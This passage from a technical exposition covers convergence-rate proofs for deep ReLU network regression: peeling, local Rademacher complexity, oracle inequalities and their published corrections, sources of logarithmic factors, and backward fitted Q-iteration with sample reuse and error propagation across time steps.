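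| (1/n)·Σ ξᵢ·(f(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ)) | ≤ c₁·( ‖f − g‖ₙ + ε ) · sqrt( (v·log n + u)/n ).

Chai and colleagues refer to standard chaining followed by peeling for the proof. Chaining bounds the noise average over the functions within a fixed distance r of g. Dudley's integral then runs only up to r, and for this kind of entropy it is of order r·sqrt(v·log n), as long as r is not much smaller than 1/n. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − exp(−u), the noise average is at most a constant times r·sqrt((v·log n + u)/n) for all these functions.

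The distance between g and the ERM depends on the noise, so we can't set r equal to it. Setting r to the largest distance in the class would be valid, but it would lose the proportionality that makes the rate fast.

Peeling solves this by dividing the class into shells around g. Suppose all distances are at most 1. The first shell contains the functions at distances between ½ and 1, the next those between ¼ and ½, and so on down to ε. A ball of radius ε around g contains the rest. In each shell we apply the chaining bound with r equal to the outer radius, which is at most twice the distance of any function in the shell. A union bound over the shells makes these bounds hold simultaneously at all distances, including the random distance of the ERM.

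There are about log₂(1/ε) shells, which is why the failure probability contains the factor log(1/ε). This factor has little effect. At ε = 0.001 there are ten shells, and adding log 10 ≈ 2.3 to u restores the original confidence. Chai and colleagues use the lemma with ε = sqrt(v·log n/n), which gives at most about ½·log₂ n shells. The increase in u is then of order log log n, which is smaller than the v·log n already under the square root. They can therefore drop the factor and state the resulting bound with probability 1 − exp(−u), if the constants are allowed to change.

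### Combining the two lemmas

Let a be the largest difference between g and f₀, let D = ‖fₙ − g‖ₙ, and let s² = (v·log n + u)/n. Since D² is at most 2‖fₙ − f₀‖ₙ² + 2a², the basic inequality and the noise bound give

D² ≤ 4a² + 4c₁·(D + s)·s.

As in the finite class, the unknown error appears on both sides. The product 4c₁·D·s is at most ½D² + 8c₁²·s², so we can move ½D² to the left, and D² is then at most a constant times a² + s². The norm comparison carries this over to the population. With probability at least 1 − c·exp(−u),

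‖fₙ − f₀‖² ≤ C·( a² + v·log n/n + u/n ).

The confidence requirement adds only u/n to the bound. At n = 1,000,000 and a failure probability of 0.05, u/n is about 0.000003 before constants, whereas the confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality was 0.0014. A larger network lowers a and raises v, so the final rate depends on how the network size is chosen.

Ordinary regression needs one event for the noise and one for the norm comparison. Chai and colleagues have c = 3 because they need a second norm comparison for the systematic errors in the labels.

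### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, put this argument into a form that does not depend on a particular kind of cover. Let ψ(r) be an upper bound, up to a constant, on the expected Rademacher complexity of the excess losses with variance at most r. Suppose that ψ does not decrease and that ψ(r)/√r does not increase. Then, unless ψ is zero everywhere, there is exactly one positive number r* with

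ψ(r*) = r*.

Under the variance condition, with probability at least 1 − exp(−u), the mean excess loss of every function in the class is at most a constant times its sample average, plus C·(r* + u/n). If f₀ is in the class, the sample average of the ERM's excess loss is at most zero, so the ERM's excess risk is at most C·(r* + u/n).

Linear functions of ten inputs show how the fixed point arises. The functions with ‖h‖² ≤ r have a Rademacher complexity of at most sqrt(10·r/n), which is 0.0032 at n = 1,000,000 and r = 1. If we ignore constants, the ERM therefore has an excess risk of at most 0.0032, so we need to consider only functions with ‖h‖² ≤ 0.0032. Setting r = 0.0032 lowers the bound to 0.00018, and repeating the step lowers it to 0.00004. The sequence converges to r* = 10/n = 0.00001, which improves the 1/sqrt(n) rate from the global complexity to 1/n.

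For parameter-counting covers, ψ(r) is of order sqrt(r·v·log n/n), and r* is of order v·log n/n. This agrees with the bound from the two lemmas.

Localisation barely improves the rate for norm-based covers, which have entropy R²/ε². Every halving of the radius contributes equally to their Dudley integral, so removing the large radii reduces it only slightly, and r* is still of order R·log n/√n. Classes with entropy of order ε^(−p), for p between 0 and 2, fall between these cases and have r* of order n^(−2/(2+p)). For example, the rate is n^(−2/3) at p = 1.

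### An oracle inequality in expectation

An oracle inequality compares the fitted function with the function that someone who knew f₀ would pick from the class. Schmidt-Hieber proves one with explicit constants for the error averaged over samples. The noise is standard normal, f₀ and the networks take values in [0, b] with b ≥ 1, and the cover uses the largest difference over all inputs. For every θ and ε between 0 and 1, provided that N(ε) is at least 3,

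E‖fₙ − f₀‖² ≤ (1+θ)² · [ A + b²·(18·log N(ε) + 72)/(nθ) + 32·ε·b + O ].

Here A is the smallest value of ‖g − f₀‖² in the class, and O is the expected optimisation error. A small θ brings the factor in front of A close to 1 but increases the entropy term.

For each centre of the cover, Schmidt-Hieber compares the squared distance from f₀ on the sample with the squared distance on a ghost sample. He divides the difference by the centre's distance from f₀, or by b·sqrt(log N(ε)/n) if that is larger. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound then control the largest of these ratios. Because of the division, this bound allows only a small deviation for a centre close to f₀, so the proof needs no peeling into shells. It also needs no chaining.

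The noise term is handled in the same way. Dividing the noise sum at each centre by √n times the centre's distance from f₀ on the sample gives a standard normal variable. The largest of N squared standard normal variables has expected value at most 3·log N + 1. The ERM need not be a centre, but it lies within ε of one, and the terms in ε account for the difference.

Schmidt-Hieber also proves that the expected error is at least (1−θ)²·O, minus a remainder of the same form as the entropy and rounding terms. If the remainder is small, a network whose training loss stays far above its global minimum therefore can't predict well. For a class large enough to fit the noise, the remainder is large and the lower bound is uninformative.

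The constants determine when the faster rate gives a smaller bound. Each entry in the table is an upper bound on the excess risk, with ε chosen separately. The table uses the running example with B = 1, outputs clipped to [0,1], and f₀ in the class. For labels in [0,1], applying the finite-class argument to a cover gives the bound 10.7·(log N(ε) + log(1/δ))/n + 6ε. The last column is the bound in expectation with θ = 1, where the entropy term is 72·log N(ε)/n. That bound is for noise with variance 1, whereas labels in [0,1] have variance at most ¼.

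| Sample size n | 2Δ from a single cover | Localised, labels in [0,1] | In expectation, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 10^10 | 0.015 | 0.0013 | 0.0090 |
| 10^12 | 0.0016 | 0.000015 | 0.00010 |

With a hundred million sample points, localisation hardly helps, and the bound in expectation is much larger than 2Δ. It falls below 2Δ only at about three billion points.

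### Two sets of corrections

Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning*, uses the oracle inequality from the 2017 version of Schmidt-Hieber's paper and reports flaws in its proof, such as an incorrect use of a uniform bound to derive the risk of an estimator.

Steps of this kind are easy to get wrong because which centre is closest to the ERM depends on the sample. That centre's average squared distance from f₀ on the sample therefore generally doesn't have the population value as its mean, just as the best of the coin-flipping rules in the first section had a misleadingly low error rate. A valid proof has to bound the mean of the largest deviation over the centres, which can be much bigger than the largest of the individual means.

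Suzuki found that the flaws can be repaired by adding log(1/ε) to the entropy in the statement and replacing the rounding term ε·b with ε·b². With ε = 1/n, as in Suzuki's application, the first change adds only 13.8 nats at a million sample points, where the entropy is about a million nats. Neither change affects the rates. The March 2019 version of Schmidt-Hieber's paper contains the proof described above, which takes the maximum over all centres, and its statement needs neither change.

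*Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) fixes smaller errors that remained in that version. It restores missing factors of b in the proof of the oracle inequality. One belongs in the smallest allowed divisor, b·sqrt(log N(ε)/n), and another in the exponent of Bernstein's inequality. The two cancel, so the tail bound keeps its form and the conclusion still holds. The correction also doubles the grid spacing in the entropy lemma so that the number of grid points matches the stated bound.

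The main change concerns a different theorem, which gives rates for functions f₀ built by composing simpler ones. The theorem required the network's depth to be at least a sum with one term for each stage of the composition. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu multiply each term by a weight that depends on the smoothness of the functions and the number of variables. For a stage with smoothness 2 in one variable, the weight is 3/5 if no rough function follows, which weakens the requirement, and 3/2 if a function with smoothness ¼ follows, which makes it stricter. They also state that the theorem's constants depend on those hidden in its conditions on depth, width and sparsity.

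### From expectation to high probability

A high-probability bound with an additive u/n implies a bound in expectation, because integrating its exponential tail adds only a constant times 1/n. A bound in expectation implies only a weaker high-probability bound. If the expected excess risk is at most ρ, then by Markov's inequality the excess risk is at most ρ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For ρ = 0.001, this bound is 0.02 at δ = 0.05, but 10 at δ = 0.0001, which is useless for predictions in [0,1] because the excess risk is then never more than 1. The expectation alone gives no better bound, since a method with excess risk 1 on one training sample in a thousand and 0 on all others also has an expected excess risk of 0.001.

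Schmidt-Hieber's proof of the expectation bound first derives exponential tail bounds for the largest ratio and then integrates them. We can instead keep the tail bounds and apply Bernstein's inequality directly to the sample, which avoids the need for a ghost sample. The largest of the normal variables also has an exponential tail. For u up to log N(ε), this gives an oracle inequality with probability 1 − c·exp(−u) and an extra term of order b²·u/n. This inequality contains the optimisation error of the actual training run, not the mean error, so if we know only the mean, we need Markov's inequality for that term.

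When the expectation bound concerns a supremum over the class, a second route is to apply McDiarmid's inequality. But this adds a term of order sqrt(u/n), which is larger than the fast rate when the entropy is well below √n. Talagrand's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for suprema, also uses the variance. For functions with variance at most r, it adds only sqrt(r·u/n) + u/n, up to constants, which preserves the fast rate. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson obtain their u/n term this way.

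Neither inequality applies directly to the excess risk of the ERM, because one sample point can change which function has the smallest average loss. For example, if the class contains only the constant functions 0 and 1, flipping one label can change the majority label and therefore the prediction for every input.

If only a bound on the expected excess risk is available, changing the training procedure can still give high confidence. One can train 20 networks on separate samples, each with an expected excess risk of at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, each has an excess risk of at most 2ρ with probability at least one half. The probability that all 20 exceed 2ρ is therefore at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million. One can then use m held-back data points to select a good network, which multiplies the 2ρ bound by a constant factor and adds a term of order log(20/δ)/m. However, each network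 is trained on less than a twentieth of the data.

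## Where the logarithmic factors come from and which can be removed

The localised bound is a multiple of a² + v·log n/n, where a is the approximation error and v grows with the network. The network size that minimises this sum determines how fast the error falls with n. Published rates for the same regression problem differ by powers of log n. At a million sample points, log³ n is about 2,600 and log⁶ n is about 7 million. Most of these factors come from the network class or from the proof, but some are unavoidable for any method.

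### Balancing approximation against estimation

Chai and colleagues consider functions f₀ built by composing simpler ones. If a component has smoothness β and depends on t variables, its difficulty is measured by β/t, and γ is the smallest such ratio. A function of one variable with bounded slope has γ = 1. They use the result that a network of width W and depth L can approximate f₀ to within (WL)^(−2γ). They fit J networks together, one for each possible action in a decision problem, so the entropy is J times that of a single network. If v is of order J(WL)², the bound on the squared error is, up to constants,

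(WL)^(−4γ) + J(WL)²·log n/n.

The first term falls as the network grows and the second rises. They are equal when (WL)^(4γ+2) = n/(J·log n), which gives

WL = ( n/(J·log n) )^(1/(4γ+2)) and squared error of order ( J·log n/n )^(2γ/(2γ+1)).

For γ = 1, J = 1 and n = 1,000,000, WL is about 6.5 and each term is 0.00058. Without the logarithm, each term would be 0.0001. The logarithm increases each term by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), about 5.8, rather than log n, because balancing the terms with the logarithm included gives a slightly smaller network.

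The exponent 2γ/(2γ+1) is the same as for classical methods such as splines, although deep networks appear to approximate functions much more efficiently. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) explains why. For functions with r derivatives in d variables, polynomials with q coefficients reach an error of order q^(−r/d), whereas deep ReLU networks of fixed width with about q weights reach q^(−2r/d). But the networks also have a much larger metric entropy, of order q² or more, so their advantage disappears when complexity is measured in bits instead of parameters. Mao and Xu also give a formula with three adjustable parameters that can approximate every continuous function on [0,1] arbitrarily closely, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of a class's complexity.

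### Checking the logarithms in one proof

In their proof, Chai and colleagues write v = J(WL)²·log(WL), which has one more logarithmic factor than the balance above. Since log(WL) is of order log n at the best network size, this v leads to the rate (J·log² n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)), but their theorem states the rate with log n in place of log² n.

The stated rate is still correct, because the additional factor is unnecessary. A factor of log(WL) is typical of pseudo-dimension bounds, which allow weights of any size. The networks in this theorem have weights of at most B, with log B of order log n. The rounding cover of Ou and Bölcskei therefore applies, and its entropy is at most a constant times

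W²L·( L·log((W+1)B) + log(1/ε) ).

If W is at most a power of n, log((W+1)B) is of order log n, and the whole expression is at most a constant times (WL)²·log(n/ε). The two lemmas behind the localised bound require an entropy of the form v·log(e·b·n/ε). This form already includes the logarithmic factor, so v = J(WL)² is enough.

The printed network size also needs a correction. The proof sets WL to the order of (J/n)^(1/(4γ+2)), which is less than 1 whenever n exceeds J. The fraction has to be inverted, and the size also has to include log n. If the size omits log n, the estimation term is log n times (J/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)), and the factor in the example is 13.8 instead of 5.8. Chai and colleagues do include log n in the network size in a later proof in the same paper, on transition densities.

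Peeling adds far less to the bound than the other sources of logarithms. At a million sample points it adds 2.3/n before constants, whereas the other logarithms multiply the entropy. In a related lemma, Chai and colleagues absorb the number of shells, which is of order log n, into the exponential exp(−c·n·t²) by raising the constant c by 1. Absorbing a factor must lower c, but this error does not affect the result, because t² is at least of order v·log n/n and halving c therefore works.

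### How the other logarithms enter

The radius of the cover contributes log(1/ε), which is log n at ε = 1/n. Chaining removed this term from the global bound for parameter-counting covers, but it does not remove it after localisation. Dudley's integral then runs only up to a small radius r, and the average of log(A/u) over radii u below r is log(A/r) + 1. Since r shrinks as n grows, a term of order log n remains. Removing it would require covering only the functions within r of the target, with an entropy that depends on r/u rather than on u alone.

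Depth is often of order log n because the usual construction approximates a smooth function locally by polynomials, and the network has to compute the products in them. Each additional layer of a ReLU network can reduce the error in these products by a factor of four, so an accuracy of 1/n takes about ½·log₂ n layers, or about ten for a million sample points.

The theorem of Schmidt-Hieber shows how several logarithms accumulate. Let φ be the rate without logarithms. His networks have weights of at most 1, a depth L of at least order log n, and about nφ·log n nonzero weights. The bound on the expected squared error is a constant times

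φ·L·log² n,

which is at least of order φ·log³ n. One logarithm comes from the number of nonzero weights, which itself contains log n because every product needs that many layers. The other two come from the L·log W digits that each weight needs, with W a power of n. The choice of positions for the nonzero weights does not raise the power, because its cost is only added to L·log W.

The bound B on the weights enters the entropy through the term L·log B. If B is constant, this term grows only with the depth L. If B is a power of n, the term is of order L·log n. If the weights are unbounded, the proof has to bound the entropy by the pseudo-dimension, which is of order (WL)²·log(WL), times log(n/ε).

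Unbounded noise can add another logarithm. The largest of n standard normal variables is about sqrt(2·log n), or 5.3 for a million of them. A proof that needs bounded labels can truncate them near this level, but this multiplies an entropy term of the form b²·log N(ε)/n by about 2·log n, or 28 when n is a million. Ou and Bölcskei, like Schmidt-Hieber, avoid this factor for normal noise by bounding the noise term directly, so their bound contains the noise variance σ² instead of the squared truncation level.

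A similar problem occurs in classification with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which is infinite if that probability is zero. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, therefore cap the logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities, and the cap multiplies their risk bound. If all predicted probabilities are at least 1/n, a cap of log n changes nothing, so the bound gains one factor of log n. This factor depends on how the error is measured. An earlier analysis they cite also truncates the ratio but measures the error in Hellinger distance, a bounded distance between probability distributions, and the truncation level does not appear in its result.

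The table below compares four regression theorems for functions of one variable with bounded slope. Each rate is n^(−2/3) times a logarithmic factor, with constants omitted. Ou and Bölcskei report the log⁶ n factor in the second row as the best earlier result for very deep, fully connected networks.

| Theorem | Network class | Logarithmic factor | Factor at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber | Sparse, weights at most 1 | log³ n | 2,600 |
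| Earlier result for very deep networks | Fixed width, unlimited weights | log⁶ n | 7 million |
| Chai and colleagues | Fully connected, weights up to a power of n | (log n)^(2/3) | 5.8 |
| Ou and Bölcskei | Fixed width, weights at most 1 | none | 1 |

If the constant is 1, log³ n·n^(−2/3) falls below 1 at about n = 42,000, while log⁶ n·n^(−2/3) does so only at about n = 2.5 × 10^13. A rate that is optimal up to logarithmic factors can therefore fail to give a useful bound at realistic sample sizes.

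### How Ou and Bölcskei remove log⁶ n

Ou and Bölcskei consider functions on [0,1] whose values and slopes lie between −1 and 1, and labels with normal noise. They fit a network with a fixed width, a depth of order n^(1/6) and weights of at most 1, and clip its output to [−1, 1]. They prove that the exact ERM has an expected squared error of at most a constant times n^(−2/3), where the constant depends only on the noise.

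The proof uses the same balance, with an approximation result that needs no large weights. At fixed width, the approximation error is at most a constant times 1/L². A suitable multiple of n^(1/6) for L makes it at most n^(−1/3)/4, so its square is at most n^(−2/3)/16. Ou and Bölcskei choose this last value as the radius of the cover. Because W is constant and B = 1, the entropy is at most a constant times

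L·( L + log n ).

The log n comes from the radius and is added to L. Since L is of order n^(1/6), it eventually exceeds log n, so the entropy is of order L², or n^(1/3). Dividing by n gives n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, n^(1/6) overtakes log n at about 24 million sample points.

The earlier theorem also had an approximation error of order 1/L², but its networks needed arbitrarily large weights, so the proof had to rely on the VC dimension. Ou and Bölcskei attribute the improvement to an approximation result with bounded weights, which lets them use covering numbers instead. They state that the logarithms also disappear for functions of several variables, but give the details only for functions of one variable.

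This rate requires very precise weights. The networks have only about n^(1/6) weights, but they must approximate a function class whose entropy is of order n^(1/3) at the relevant accuracy. Each weight therefore needs on the order of n^(1/6) bits. A network of this size with a fixed number of bits per weight cannot reach that accuracy when n is large.

Ou and Bölcskei also give a general condition under which the ERM reaches the optimal rate. The squared approximation error must be at most a constant times the optimal rate, and the entropy of the network class at most a constant times that of the class of possible functions f₀, with each entropy measured at a suitable radius. Extra logarithms in the rate therefore often mean that the network class is larger than the problem requires.

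### Which logarithms no method can avoid

To show that n^(−2/3) is optimal, Ou and Bölcskei use a theorem of Yang and Barron about every possible estimation method. Let κ solve

κ² = (log of the packing number of the function class at κ)/n.

Then no method can have a worst-case expected squared error below a constant times κ². For the functions with bounded slope, the logarithm of the packing number is of order 1/κ, so κ³ is of order 1/n and κ² is of order n^(−2/3).

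The theorem excludes classes whose entropy grows only like log(1/ε), including every network class of fixed size with bounded weights. For such classes the formula would give a rate of order S·log n/n, which can be too large. Linear functions of ten inputs, for example, have an entropy of about 10·log(1/ε), but the localised bound on their excess risk was of order 10/n. Their global entropy grows as the covering radius shrinks, but the entropy of a ball of radius r, covered at radius r/2, does not depend on r.

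The number of parameters is a necessary factor. For least squares with normal noise, Deng and colleagues prove an upper bound in terms of S − H, where S is the number of weights and H is the number of hidden units that can be rescaled. Their asymptotic lower bound shows that this dependence cannot be improved.

A short calculation shows that networks, unlike linear functions, can also have an unavoidable log n. Take one input, uniform on [0,1], and one hidden layer of three units, with weights of at most 1. This class has ten parameters. Divide [0,1] into m equal intervals. For an interval with left end l, centre c and right end r, the network

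½·ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − c) + ½·ReLU(x − r)

is zero outside the interval and rises to a peak of 1/(4m) at its centre. Suppose that f₀ is one of these m functions and that the noise has variance 1. The squared distance between any two of them is 1/(24m³). By Fano's inequality, a standard bound on how well one can tell several distributions apart, any method picks the wrong interval with probability at least

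1 − ( n/(48m³) + log 2 ) / log m,

on average over the m functions. Choose m so that m³·log m is about n/24. The failure probability is then close to ½ for large n, and whenever the method fails, its squared error is at least a quarter of the squared distance, which is log m/(4n). Since log m is about a third of log n, the worst-case expected error of every method is at least of order log n/n.

The logarithm cannot be removed in this case because the m peaks are all close to the zero function but farther from one another than from zero. Covering a small ball around zero therefore takes more and more functions as the ball shrinks. The calculation considers the hardest function at each sample size, so the error for one fixed f₀ may still fall like 1/n. It also supports only a single factor of log n, not higher powers such as log³ n.

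### When ERM pays a logarithm and other learners do not

The ERM can have its own disadvantage, because several functions may fit the sample equally well. Suppose all labels are zero, without noise, and the inputs are again uniform on [0,1]. The largest gap between neighbouring sample points is about log n/n, or 0.001 at n = 10,000. If the weights are unbounded, a network with three hidden units can have a peak of height 1 inside this gap and be zero at every sample point. This network is an ERM with an excess risk of about 0.0003, but the zero network is also an ERM and has no excess risk. With weights of at most 1, the peak can be no higher than a quarter of the gap's width, and the excess risk falls to about 2 × 10^(−11).

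For some classes, no way of choosing among the ERMs avoids the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and the class consists of the rules that label exactly one input 1 and the rest 0. The correct rule is chosen at random, and inputs are drawn uniformly from the 999 that it labels 0. After 5,000 sample points, about seven of these 999 have not appeared. Every ERM must label one unseen input 1, and the sample does not show which one is correct. The ERM's choice is wrong about 85% of the time, and its error rate is then 0.001.

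A learner that may output a rule outside the class can do better by predicting 1 only at inputs it has seen labelled 1. In this example it never makes an error. For any distribution over the inputs and any correct rule in the class, its expected error rate is at most 1/(e·n), or 0.00007 here. With m inputs and a sample of size n = ½·m·log m, the ERM's error rate is of order log n/n, which is larger than this bound by a factor of order log n.

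Auer and Ortner showed in 2007 that for some classes of classifiers, whether this logarithm appears depends on which ERM is used. Hanneke proved in 2016 that a majority vote over ERMs trained on overlapping parts of the sample avoids it for every class of finite VC dimension, provided that some classifier in the class makes no errors.

These results do not show that every ERM over a standard network class has a logarithmic factor in its error that other learners avoid. The lower bound from the m peaks applies to all methods, so it does not show that the ERM does worse than others. In the example without noise, choosing the network with the smallest weights among those with zero training loss would give the zero network.

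## Fitting networks backwards over time steps

In ordinary regression, the sample includes the labels. In a decision problem with several steps, the label for an early step is the total reward that would follow if all later decisions were optimal, which is not observed. The usual method fits a network for the last step first and uses its predictions to compute labels for the step before. Each fit is an ERM, but after the first, the labels come from a network trained on the same data, so that network's errors carry over into the new one.

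### Finite-horizon problems and the Q-function

A finite-horizon decision problem has T steps. At step t the decision maker sees a state s, chooses one of J actions a, receives a random reward r and moves to a random next state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend on t, s and a, but on nothing earlier. A discount factor λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of everything after the current step. The Q-function Q_t(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from step t onwards for a decision maker who takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. With max h(s′, ·) for the maximum of h(s′, a′) over all actions a′, it satisfies the Bellman equation

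Q_t(s, a) = E[ r + λ·max Q_(t+1)(s′, ·) | s, a ], where Q_(T+1) = 0.

If the probabilities are known, backward induction solves this equation for t = T, then for T − 1, and so on. The best action at each step is the one with the largest Q_t.

Chai and colleagues test their method on a two-step problem in which states and actions are 1 or −1 and λ = 1. The first step pays nothing. The second state X₂ is 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−X₁ − A₁)), and the expected reward at the second step is

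1 + X₁ + A₁ + X₁A₁ + A₂·(1 + X₂ + A₁).

The best A₂ has the same sign as the bracket, so the last term contributes 3 if X₂ and A₁ are both 1, and 1 otherwise. If X₁ = A₁ = 1, then X₂ is 1 with probability 0.88, and Q₁(1, 1) = 4 + 0.88·3 + 0.12·1 = 6.76. The same calculation gives Q₁(−1, 1) = 2, and Q₁ = 1 in both states if A₁ = −1. The best first action is therefore 1 in either state.

In practice the probabilities are unknown, and the data consist of n independent trajectories, each a record of states, actions and rewards over all T steps. The backward method fits a network f_T to the rewards of the last step. At every earlier step it computes the targets

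ŷᵢ = rᵢ + λ·max f_(t+1)(s′ᵢ, ·)

and takes f_t to be the ERM for squared loss with these targets as labels. Fitted Q-iteration is the same procedure for problems without a last step, with the number of the iteration in place of the time step.

Statistical theory for such methods goes back at least to 2005. Murphy bounded the loss from using a policy that Q-learning derives from one batch of finite-horizon trajectories, such as those collected in medical studies. Egloff applied uniform deviation bounds to optimal stopping, where the only decision at each step is whether to stop or continue, as when choosing when to exercise an option.

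### Where the ERM proof fails

For a fixed function h, the targets r + λ·max h(s′, ·) are ordinary labels. Their mean given the state and action is the Bellman update of h,

U(h)(s, a) = E[ r + λ·max h(s′, ·) | s, a ].

The proof for least squares treats each label as this mean plus noise, and requires the noise to have mean zero given the input. When h = f_(t+1), the noise can have a nonzero mean, because f_(t+1) was fitted to the same trajectories, with s′ᵢ as one of the inputs. The noise terms of different trajectories also depend on one another, because they all contain f_(t+1).

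Taking a supremum over all networks at step t does not solve this problem. A uniform deviation bound requires that, for each network fixed in advance, the loss is a fixed function of the data point. Here the label depends on the whole sample, so the loss does too, even for such a network.

The resulting error can be large, even with two steps and two actions. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the action, so both Q-functions are zero. Suppose also that no state occurs twice and that f₂ memorises the data, returning the stored reward at every recorded state-action pair and 0 elsewhere. At a recorded second state, f₂ is 1 or −1 for the action taken and 0 for the other. Its maximum over actions is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the targets for the first step have mean 0.5. Even if the first-step class contains only constants,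 the fit is about 0.5 instead of 0. On new trajectories, f₂ would return 0 for both actions, so the targets would be correct.

### Fresh data at every step

One remedy is to divide the trajectories into T groups and fit f_t on group t only. The network f_(t+1) then depends only on other groups, so we can treat it as fixed when fitting f_t on group t. The theorems for ordinary regression apply, with U(f_(t+1)) as the function to estimate.

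Sample splitting reduces the sample size for each fit from n to n/T. It uses only one transition from each trajectory, so with 100 steps it ignores 99% of the recorded transitions. For a network of fixed size, the localised bound grows by a factor of about T. If the network size is chosen to balance approximation and estimation error, the rate (log n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)) grows by a factor of about T^(2γ/(2γ+1)), which is 21.5 for γ = 1 and T = 100. Chai and colleagues describe sample splitting as common but statistically inefficient. The inefficiency matters less in option pricing, where a simulator can generate more trajectories with extra computation. Fan, Wang, Xie and Yang's 2020 analysis of deep Q-learning also uses a new independent sample at every iteration. This idealises experience replay, in which the algorithm draws past transitions at random from a large store.

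Taking the maximum of estimated action values can bias a target upwards even when the estimates come from fresh data. Suppose two actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is on average 0.056 too high. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, identify this overestimation as a weakness of targets that contain a maximum. Double DQN reduces the overestimation by using one network to select the action and another to evaluate it.

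### A bound for every possible next-step function

Instead of using new data, one can prove a bound that holds for all pairs (f, h) at once, where f is a possible fit at step t and h a possible fit at step t + 1. The bound then applies to f_(t+1), even though it depends on the data, because it is one of the functions h. The union bound runs over pairs of covering centres, so the entropies of the two classes add.

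This requires a cover for the maxima that appear in the targets. If two lists of J numbers differ by at most ε in every position, their maxima also differ by at most ε. Suppose that each action has its own network from a class with covering number N(ε). Replacing each of the J networks by its nearest centre then changes the maximum by at most ε. There are N(ε)^J ways to choose the J centres, and hence

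log N_max(ε) ≤ J·log N(ε).

Chai and colleagues use this bound. In the running example with ε = 0.01 and nine actions, it gives 8.6 million nats instead of 0.96 million. The factor J disappears if a single network takes the action as an input, because one centre then approximates the predictions for all actions. It also disappears in optimal stopping when the payoff from stopping is a known function of the state, since only the value of continuing needs a cover.

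Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, use such a product of covers to justify reusing one sample of n independent transitions in every iteration. Their problem has no last step and no discounting, and the aim is a high average reward per step. For each pair (f, h) they consider the excess loss

(f(s, a) − r − max h(s′, ·))² − (U(h)(s, a) − r − max h(s′, ·))².

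Because h is fixed, its mean is exactly ‖f − U(h)‖², and its variance is at most a constant multiple of that mean. Bernstein's inequality therefore gives a fast rate for each pair of centres. Let f_k be the function that supplies the targets at iteration k, let g be the ERM fitted to them, and suppose that rewards lie in [−R, R]. With probability at least 1 − δ, all I iterations satisfy

‖g − U(f_k)‖² ≤ 60·(k+2)²·R²·log( 2I·N_k·N_(k+1)/δ )/n + 3ε + 13·β.

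N_k is the covering number of the k-th class at a radius proportional to ε/(kR). The factor (k+2)² appears because, without discounting, the functions can grow by R at every iteration. The union bound over iterations contributes the logarithm of the number of iterations.

The targets at each step depend only on the most recent fit, so the bound involves the entropies of just two neighbouring classes, however many steps there are. If the two classes are equally large, including both entropies roughly doubles the sample size needed for a given accuracy, whereas splitting the sample over 100 steps multiplies the required size by about 100.

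The last term, β, is the inherent Bellman error. It is the squared distance between U(h) and its best approximation in the class at iteration k + 1, for the worst h in the class at iteration k. Assuming β = 0 is called Bellman completeness. This assumption is stronger than assuming that the class contains the Q-function, because it applies to the update of every function that training might return. Splitting the sample needs a similar condition, because its regressions also estimate U(f_(t+1)).

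### Treating the next-step error as bias

Chai and colleagues avoid completeness by comparing f_t with Q_t instead of with U(f_(t+1)). They write each target as

ŷᵢ = Q_t(sᵢ, aᵢ) + ξᵢ + bᵢ,

where

ξᵢ = rᵢ + λ·max Q_(t+1)(s′ᵢ, ·) − Q_t(sᵢ, aᵢ),

bᵢ = λ·( max f_(t+1)(s′ᵢ, ·) − max Q_(t+1)(s′ᵢ, ·) ).

The noise ξᵢ contains the true Q-function, which does not depend on the sample. The Bellman equation implies that ξᵢ has mean zero given the state and action, so the noise lemma for least squares applies as before. Reusing the data affects only bᵢ, which the proof treats as a systematic error in the label.

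To see how such an error affects the fit, suppose there is no noise and the class contains Q_t. Let ‖b‖ₙ be the root-mean-square size of the bᵢ. Then Q_t is at distance ‖b‖ₙ from the labels. The ERM is at least as close to them, so it is within 2‖b‖ₙ of Q_t and its squared error is at most 4‖b‖ₙ².

We still have to bound ‖b‖ₙ by the error of f_(t+1) on new data. Let e_t be the mean squared error of f_t over the distribution of recorded states and actions at step t. The comparison between sample and population norms, applied to the class of maxima with its J-fold entropy, shows that ‖b‖ₙ² is at most 1.5 times the mean of b² plus a remainder of the same order as the estimation error already in the bound. Now suppose that in every state, each action is recorded with probability at least p. The squared difference between two maxima is at most the largest squared difference over the actions, which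 is at most the sum of the squared differences over all actions. That sum is at most 1/p times their average over the recorded actions, so the mean of b² is at most (λ²/p)·e_(t+1).

Let α be the error of an ordinary regression with correct labels, for which Chai and colleagues obtain the rate (J·log n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)) plus u/n. Up to a constant factor on the right-hand side,

e_t ≤ α + κ·e_(t+1), with κ = λ²/p.

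Since e_(T+1) = 0, applying this inequality repeatedly gives

e_t ≤ α·( 1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^(T−t) ).

For κ below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − κ), however long the horizon. At κ = 1 it equals the number of steps, and above 1 it grows exponentially. With κ = 1.1, an error made 100 steps later is multiplied by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The table gives the whole sum, which is the factor by which α grows.

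| κ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | 138,000 |
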